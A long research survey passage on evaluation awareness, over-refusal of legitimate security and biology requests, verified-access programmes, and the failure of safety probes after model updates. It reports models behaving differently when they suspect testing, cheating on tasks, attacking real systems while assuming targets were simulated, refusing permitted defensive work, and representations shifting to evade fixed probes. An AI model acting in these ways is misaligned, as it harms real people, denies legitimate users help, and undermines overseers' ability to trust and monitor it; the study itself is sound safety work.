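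Other methods had similar limits. When van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in OLMo2-1B's instruction training data, the model gave the year as 2223, but the year implied by its grammar was 2022. Directly editing the model's weights could change either year, but changing one barely affected the other.

A model may therefore state today's date correctly while other parts of its behaviour still reflect an earlier date. This could help explain why Gemini 3 Pro treated a stated date as part of a scenario, but the experiment measured verb tense, not whether models accept recent news. It also did not cover the most capable models of late 2026, and there appears to be no published test of how often those models reject true dates or events.

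### Suspicion of being tested

Gemini wrongly suspected that it was being tested, when an ordinary user had asked the question. The same suspicion is correct in formal safety tests, such as those that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs on new models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that allow people to oversee models are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

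The 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 has the same suspicion when a customer asks it to fix a program. Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have published that number.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared how an older model, GPT-5.2, behaved in tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. They gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They also used automated monitors to search the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how somebody might be checking or grading it.

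| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

In real use, GPT-5.2 wrote about being in an alignment test in roughly 18 of every 100,000 conversations. In many of the real conversations it classified as tests, users were informally trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, both of which are easy to confuse with an exam.

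This is good evidence that the suspicion rarely carried over into ordinary ChatGPT use. But Williams and colleagues excluded the company's coding agent, business accounts, and conversations with attached files from this comparison. Long jobs with access to files and networks look more like safety tests, so suspicion might be more common there. The monitors also detect only suspicion that the model writes down.

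*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test in the environment from signs in the task itself. An unrealistic file might reveal a test and never appear in real work. Some tasks, however, would raise suspicion in any setting. A model asked to manage a system where a mistake could be catastrophic may suspect a test because people rarely give such work to AI. As people start to do so, the assumption that such tasks are tests becomes outdated, but models could keep making it in real use.

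### Real people mistaken for simulated ones

The most serious documented errors of this kind happened in tests with access to the real world. In a July 2026 exercise, the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

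In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. The model was in a test, as it believed, but it wrongly inferred that everyone it encountered was part of the test.

But a mistaken assumption may not fully explain the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning describes the people as simulated.

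In four other incidents, the false assumption came from the instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from testing and training, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

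These incidents show that mistaking the real world for a simulation can do harm, but not that it happens often in customers' conversations.

### Making behaviour independent of the suspicion

A model that wrongly suspects a test during real work might not behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models acted when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did change its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. So if a model at work took a genuine restriction for a puzzle to solve, that mistake about purpose could do more harm than suspecting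 a test.

Newer models may react differently to signs of a test than older ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the research very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. If the result holds more widely, a model that wrongly suspected a test would cheat less in real work than one that was confident it wasn't being tested.

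*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's written principles for Claude, under which the model should behave the same way in tests and in real use. Claude may mention that it suspects a test, but should "behave as if the consequences may be real". This makes sense when one error would do far more harm than the other. If attacking a real person does 99 times as much harm as needlessly failing an exercise, the model should hold back whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the person is real.

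It is harder to tell how well the models follow this advice. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits and found that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that the company says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the four cybersecurity incidents, but it found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its newer production models. It thinks changes to its training environments caused the decline. It has also added a test with a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

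## Refusals of harmless requests in new uses

*Over-refusal* is a language model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In 2023, for example, some chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a process, which is the programmer's term for stopping a program that has frozen. Newer models rarely refuse that question, but they still refuse harmless requests from many security staff and biologists. Some of these refusals follow from an outdated assumption about who is asking. Others were mistakes from the beginning, or were chosen deliberately by the developer.

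### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any request, including one for bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore train it on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. People or other models also grade its answers, and the developers adjust its weights to make well-graded answers more likely. The examples may not show what makes a request harmful, so the model can learn to refuse based on any feature that separates the two groups.

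Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 training requests contain the word "kill" and 980 of them are about hurting somebody. A model that refused all 1,000 would be right 98% of the time, so training would do little to teach it the difference between killing a person and stopping a program. At a software company, where nearly everyone who uses the word wants to stop a program, those refusals would nearly always be wrong.

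*XSTest* (2023) was an early attempt to measure such mistakes. It tested how often models refused 250 harmless prompts, many of which used an alarming word in an innocent sense, and 200 harmful ones for comparison. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and nearly all the harmful ones. A model from the French company Mistral answered almost all the harmless prompts, but also many of the harmful ones.

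*XSTest* attributes the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". Rewriting the system prompt changed how often models refused, but didn't consistently make them safe without making them overcautious.

Developers can quickly train their models to pass a test of 250 prompts, so *OR-Bench* (2024) used language models to write a much larger set. One model turned harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and others filtered out any that remained dangerous. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. *OR-Bench* also includes 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. It counts a refusal as over-refusal if a safe and plausible answer was possible.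 For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a shoplifter could use the same answer. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

That pattern holds across models, so it doesn't prove that a developer must accept more of one error to reduce the other. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes experiments that trained small open models on refusals with parts removed, including a version that kept only the explanation of why the request was harmful. These changes were meant to reduce false refusals, and they made almost no difference to the models' scores on six general tests.

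### Refusal rates in 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models answered nearly everything in the older over-refusal tests but did less well on the hard part of OR-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of those prompts, and a separate screening model blocked another 17.4%. Nearly three quarters of the failures therefore came from the screening model rather than from what Opus 5 had learned.

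Anthropic says Opus 5 refuses benign requests at one of the lowest rates of any recent model. This is compatible with Jordan's result, because OR-Bench's hard prompts were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals.

In medicine, outright refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four models declined to answer open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 declined in 0.06% of 3,600 responses, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined. The older GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 0.44%, or about 16 responses. Of these, 14 were in Swahili or Zulu. These figures leave out evasive answers, since a response counted as a refusal only if it contained no useful information.

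Refusal rates for biology research prompts vary widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gives results for 36 such prompts, each tried five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. The benchmark classifies twelve of the prompts as benign, and Opus 4.7 refused those in 55 of 60 attempts. Twelve prompts are far too few to represent all of biology, and refusal rates also depend on the wording around the prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused the same 36 prompts 0.6% of the time in one framing and 86.7% in another.

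The contrast also appears within a single family of models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely over-refuse on topics such as user wellbeing and political bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. In a separate test, it refused about 35% of long tasks. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place.

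### Defenders who sound like attackers

To fix a security hole in a program, defenders need to understand the code or technique that exploits it. They ask about it in much the same words as an attacker would.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off ways into a computer) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

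Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But these rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such a word and that those requests accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another trigger.

Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals from alarming words and claims of authorisation alone, and did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.57). Using a numerical summary of each request's meaning raised the AUROC to 0.83. The models had apparently moved from reacting to single words to reacting to whole requests that resemble attacks. That helps a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, but it does little for a defender whose work resembles an attack.

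Students who mentioned that they were authorised, for instance because they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with attackers who lie. That association may well be right for a public chatbot, where anyone can claim to be authorised, but at the competition every such claim was true. Requests that combined an alarming word with a claim of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, though judging by the other rates, there were only about ten of them.

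### One threshold for two groups

The correction for a new base rate, described earlier for fraud and disease, shows why one threshold can't suit both the public and a security team. Suppose that 10% of the people who ask a public chatbot to analyse a certain exploit are attackers, compared with 0.1% in a company's security team. Suppose also that helping an attacker does nine times as much harm as refusing a defender, which again puts the threshold at 10%. (All these figures are invented.)

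On the public chatbot, the model should refuse a request that scores 50%. In the security team, the prior odds are 1/999 instead of 1/9, or 111 times lower, so the same request carries a risk of only about 0.9% and the model should answer it.

If the developer changed the threshold instead of the scores, the model would need a threshold of about 92.5% for the security team. With that threshold, it would help members of the public who had a 90% chance of being attackers. If it kept the public threshold of 10%, it would refuse requests from the security team that had a true risk of 0.1%.

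*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging a request by five properties, including how often legitimate users are likely to make it. The others concern the possible harm, the benefit to defenders and the technical difficulty. Including frequency brings the decision closer to the calculation above, but that calculation also requires the frequency among attackers, who might make the same request more often than defenders do.

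### Locked out during an attack

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading commercial models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

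Hugging Face says that safeguards blocked its own investigators while no usage policy restrained the attacker. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Companies may not always have that option. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time.

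In a much smaller case from November, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to a product they were working on. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work, according to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reviewing code and patching known issues among the tasks that need no special approval. If the engineer's account is accurate, the block was a mistake even by Anthropic's own standards.

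Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were running into high refusal rates by August. In *The safety penalty* (2026), written for Cisco's Talos security group, Bianco argues that increasingly restrictive models hamper the response to live attacks. These reports show that the problem is real and familiar to professionals, but they don't include the counts needed to estimate what share of defensive work it affects.

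### Verified access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by checking who the user is. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. From the start, OpenAI has prohibited even approved users from using the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

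In August, OpenAI added two levels of access to its Daybreak programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen requests to the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models with special training in security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced security requests each version completed in an internal test:

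| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the external safeguards hardly changed the result, so the refusals in this test came almost entirely from GPT-5.6 Sol's training. Only further training removed them. Daybreak Blue may help much more with everyday work that the test didn't cover, such as investigating a break-in.

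The 1.5% also shouldn't count as an over-refusal rate. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a program that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts browser cookies. A security researcher may have a good reason to ask for that, but most people would want a public chatbot to refuse.

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three:

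| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

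Individuals must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that tests other companies' defences also needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation. Applications for Specialized Access are reviewed in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

techtipsy objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, all for permission to protect one's own service. Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days for a decision, while the current target for the lowest level is two. Organisations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. The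 identity check remains.

Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports complaints that verified researchers can send the same request on different days and receive a detailed answer, a shortened one or a refusal.

Verification is also a crude indicator, like the one it replaces. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have only a passport to show, and individuals can apply only for the lowest level. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

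### Limiting the answer

OpenAI introduced a training approach called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. The new training instead grades the answer, rewarding usefulness and removing some or all of the reward if the content breaks the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. A model can therefore explain a risky subject in general terms and leave out the details that would make an attack possible.

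OpenAI reported that this made models more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. It also reported that their remaining mistakes were less dangerous. The approach depends less on guessing who is asking, because a general explanation does little harm even if the user is an attacker. A wrong base rate therefore affects it less than it affects a choice between answering and refusing.

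Its weakness is that a defender may need the dangerous details. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told InternetUA that it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice, or depend on a rare configuration. A general description of the flaw doesn't help the defender find out. Such an answer would count as a refusal under the definition in Campbell and colleagues' study, while *HealMed* would have counted a comparable medical answer as a success.

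### Larger dangers and false credentials

An old refusal can become more justified over time. When language models could barely write a working exploit, refusing to help with one prevented little harm. In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities that could give an attacker greater control of a popular operating system. Axios reported that OpenAI also delayed another model, Astra, after Astra showed critical hacking abilities in testing.

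In the earlier calculation, the model refused at a risk of 10% because helping an attacker did nine times as much harm as refusing a defender. If greater capabilities made helping an attacker 999 times as harmful as refusing a defender, the model should refuse at a risk of 0.1%. It should then refuse the security team's request, which carried a 0.9% risk, even though the team was as trustworthy as before.

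Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and because the block allowed it to release the model for other subjects. It took a similar position on security work such as developing exploits. Anthropic said the legitimacy of such work depends on who does it and with what authorisation, and it planned to block the work in Fable 5 until it could limit access to people it had checked.

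Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, but it still reduced false alarms below Fable 5's level at launch. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms while remaining cautious. In tests with Claude Code, however, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

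The attack on Hugging Face itself supports caution about reducing refusals. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the attackers were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals. Models that refused too much then slowed the investigation, so the incident is evidence against both too few refusals and too many.

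A stated profession is also weak evidence if attackers can claim it as easily as defenders. A good identity check can provide much stronger evidence. If 90% of defenders pass it but only 1% of attackers do, passing divides the odds of an attack by 90, which lowers a 10% risk to about 0.12%. But people can steal or borrow accounts, and an employee with real credentials can misuse them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse.

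Developers may have other reasons to be strict. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, partly because of a report that users could bypass their safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. A company in that position has an incentive to block more requests than the risk to the public alone would justify.

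### Stale priors, errors and choices

Stopping a computer process was as harmless when developers trained the first chatbots as it is now, so refusing to answer questions about it was an error from the start. The same is true of most of the failures that *XSTest* recorded. The blocked one-line fix also looks like an ordinary error, because Anthropic already meant to allow such work.

The blocks on Hugging Face fit the definition of a stale prior better. On a public service, a long stream of attack commands may well indicate an attacker, but during an investigation those commands are the evidence. The operating context had changed, even if the safeguards were only months old. This explanation assumes that the safeguards reflected a judgement about who usually sends such material. If the providers had decided to block it regardless of who sent it, as Anthropic did with biology, the refusals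 were a policy choice, and knowing more about the user would not have changed them.

A refusal leaves no record of whether the request would have led to harm, just as a declined purchase leaves no record of whether it was fraudulent. Programmes for verified users could supply some of this evidence, because Anthropic generally keeps participants' data to monitor for misuse. It could count how often approved users' requests lead to harm when its public models would have refused them. The result would apply only to people who had passed the checks, so it could justify a higher threshold for refusal for security teams but not for the public.

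## Safety filters left unchanged when the language model is updated

Besides training chatbots to refuse harmful requests, companies use *safety classifiers*, separate models that screen what users send or what the chatbot writes. Some of these filters use the language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model, instead of the text itself. Such a filter, often called a probe, can be a simple weighted sum, like the first Epic Sepsis Model, and it flags a text if the sum reaches a threshold.

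Probes need little computation because they use numbers the language model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion operations for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes work well alongside separate classifiers in detecting attempts to misuse a model for hacking. But a probe depends on the particular model whose numbers it uses, and companies update their models often.

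### A boundary drawn for one model's numbers

Suppose a model represents every text by two numbers, and a probe flags a text if the first number is larger than the second. A threat gets (6, 4) and a review of a violent film gets (4, 6), so the probe flags the threat and passes the review. Then engineers update the model, and the new version adds 3 to the second number of every text. The threat is now at (6, 7) and the review at (4, 9), so the probe passes both.

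The probe's score is the first number minus the second. The update lowered the threat's score from 2 to −1 and the review's from −2 to −5. The threat still scores higher, so the AUROC hasn't changed, and lowering the threshold from 0 to −3 would make the probe work again. A different update might swap the two numbers, which would make the probe flag the review and pass the threat. No threshold could fix that, but a newly trained probe would separate the two texts as well as the old one did.

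In both cases the threat is as dangerous as before and is worded the same way. Facebook's mask posts were different, because innocent people had started to write what only profiteers used to write. The closest earlier example is the new troponin test, which gives a different result for the same patient. An outdated probe still has a stale prior, because its operating context includes the systems around it. If x is the numbers the probe receives, P(y|x) has changed, so this is concept drift, even though nothing outside the company's computers has changed.

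Retraining a safety probe after a language model update is much easier than retraining a bank's fraud detector after a lockdown begins. The bank has to wait for disputes to learn which purchases are now risky. The company that updated its language model still has its old labelled texts, and the labels are still correct. If someone realises the probe needs retraining, the company can run the texts through the new model and train a new probe the same day.

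In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model to lower a fixed probe's score. The model's embeddings soon moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but its harmful behaviour remained. An ordinary update doesn't target the probe, so any such movement is a side effect and may be much smaller.

### A collapse under artificial drift

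Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how much movement a filter can tolerate. They used 10,000 comments, half of them rated toxic by crowdworkers, from Civil Comments, a public collection from about 50 English-language news sites. Two Qwen language models turned each comment into a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, which the researchers rescaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments, and its AUROC on new comments was between 0.85 and 0.90.

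The researchers simulated updates by altering the embeddings of the test comments, without updating either language model. They added random noise to every number, shifted all the embeddings in one direction, or rotated them. After each change, they rescaled the embeddings to length 1 and ran the old filter on them.

With a drift setting below 0.01, the filter's AUROC fell by less than 5%. Above 0.02, the filter performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.4975 at 0.028. Stronger drift made little further difference. The researchers describe 1% to 2% drift as a sharp limit beyond which the filter fails.

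The filter's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. At 90% confidence, the filter was right 56% of the time.

Logistic regression bases its confidence on a text's distance from the decision boundary. If drift lowers a comment's score from 2 to −2, the classifier goes from 88% confidence that the comment is toxic to 88% confidence that it is harmless. A team that monitors average confidence could therefore miss the failure. Confidence did fall, though, from 0.85 to 0.73. That is about a third of the largest possible drop, since confidence in a choice between two answers can't fall below 0.5.

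Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, makes such filters more fragile. Toxic and harmless comments overlapped more in the instruction-tuned model, where 18.7% were closer to the centre of the wrong group, compared with 12.3% in the base model. Under the strongest drift, AUROC fell by 41.2% for the instruction-tuned model and 39.2% for the base model. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences makes a model represent borderline comments less distinctly.

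The comparison can't support this conclusion, because the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion. Any difference between them could come from their size. The larger fall in AUROC is also weak evidence of fragility. Both filters ended up close to chance, so the larger fall may only reflect a higher starting score.

### How far the embeddings moved

The drift was much larger than 2% when the researchers added random noise. Each embedding is a list of 896 numbers with a total length of 1. Adding noise of about 0.02 to each number gives the noise a total length of about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), which turns the embedding by roughly 31°. Sahoo and colleagues give the angle as about 1°, which would be right only if the noise had a total length of 0.02.

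An angle of 1° is about right for the researchers' second method, but its effect on the AUROC is puzzling. Pushing all comments in the same direction should change their scores by nearly the same amount, like the first update in the two-number example, and leave the AUROC almost unchanged. Yet the researchers report that all three methods reduced it to between about 0.46 and 0.52 at the strongest setting, which their formulas don't explain.

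Random noise also moves each comment independently, so two nearly identical comments can end up far apart. A real update gives the model one new set of weights, which will usually move similar texts in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation and list the size of real drift as an open question.

### Probes after real updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate harmful from harmless prompts in XSTest, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a model on text that a stronger model has written.

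Distillation rotated individual prompt embeddings by roughly 16° to 38°, about as much as the random noise had rotated the comment embeddings. But the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.011. A probe only responds to movement along its own direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, much of the movement can be in other directions. Tsatsos's results also count against the claim about instruction tuning. In all four families, a probe trained on the chat model separated the prompts slightly better than one trained on the base model, and this time both models were the same size.

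*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports more damage. Duan trained probes on two chat models and tested them in 2,520 combinations of model, task, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. In about 14% of cases, fine-tuning left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70.

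The size of the loss depended heavily on the probe's task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for detecting personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, which may partly explain the milder result in that study.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information had moved but was still there. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through the old and updated models and calculating a transformation from the new embeddings back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 outdated probes, although a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or raise the AUROC above 0.70 to count as successful.

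### The same AUROC and a different threshold

A probe can fail even if its AUROC stays the same, as in the first two-number example. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a publicly released successor and kept the same probe and threshold. They made 18 comparisons covering 16 updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

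| Update | False alarms, compared with before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B chat to Qwen2.5-7B chat | 1.0 times | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
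| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table's figure is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from many splits of the data. In the last row, the probe almost stopped raising false alarms, but it also caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. A team that checked only the AUROC would have missed both changes, because the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. All 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria, which depend on the AUROC.

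Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than most users of a finished product will see. Of the four updates from one released chat model to the next, one caused more than twice as many false alarms, one halved the catches, and two did little harm. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim explicitly assume that a company leaves its probe and threshold unchanged, so the results don't show how often this happens.

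If the company has kept some harmless prompts, it can easily reset the threshold by running them through the new model and choosing the value at which the probe flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Duan's transformation did not reliably restore the rate. With one way of fitting it, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, even though the AUROC was fine.

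Shire and Kim also tested a quick check that uses only the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. It estimates the new false-alarm rate by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, and gives a warning if the rate has doubled or halved. In the first phase, it detected 92% of such changes and gave no warning in 90% of the other cases.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a different kind of probe, which receives the angles between a text's embedding and those of 315 fixed reference prompts instead of the raw embedding. If an update rotates all embeddings together, those angles stay the same. Such a probe might need less maintenance, but its threshold could still be wrong.

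### An online monitor for safety classifiers

A company can run these checks only if it knows when the model has changed. An online monitor instead tracks the scores as prompts arrive. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested the parts of such a monitor separately on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong cites the collapse that Sahoo and colleagues reported, but the experiments changed the prompts, not the models.

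One part of the monitor compares two classifiers' scores for each prompt and raises an alarm if they differ by more than they do for 95% of ordinary prompts. Leong tested this on text altered to fool the first classifier, and the best second classifier exposed 46 of 49 such texts. Disagreement might also reveal a bad model update if the second classifier doesn't read the updated model's embeddings, because the update wouldn't change its scores. It can't reveal an error that both classifiers make.

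Another part compares recent scores with old ones, much as the Toronto detector did. It stores the first 100 scores as a reference, keeps a moving window of the latest 100, and compares the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every possible score, the test calculates the share of each group at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the difference at 0.2 is 0.35.

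Leong ran the test on 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing had changed, recorded the largest difference in each, and set the alarm threshold above 97% of those maximums. In later tests without a change, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier, so 50 streams may be too few to set the threshold precisely.

An alternative to the moving window is a running measure of evidence, called a scan martingale. For each new score, the monitor calculates p, which measures how unusual the score is compared with 500 reference scores, then updates the evidence:

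new evidence = old evidence × 0.3 × p^(−0.7)

The evidence starts at 1. An ordinary score with a p of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.49, and a very unusual one with a p of 0.01 multiplies it by about 7.5. Four scores in a row with a p of 0.01 raise the evidence above 3,000, past the alarm level of 1,000. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages no more than 1, so in theory the evidence has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. The monitor keeps 50 such measures with different starting points, so the total false-alarm risk is at most 5%.

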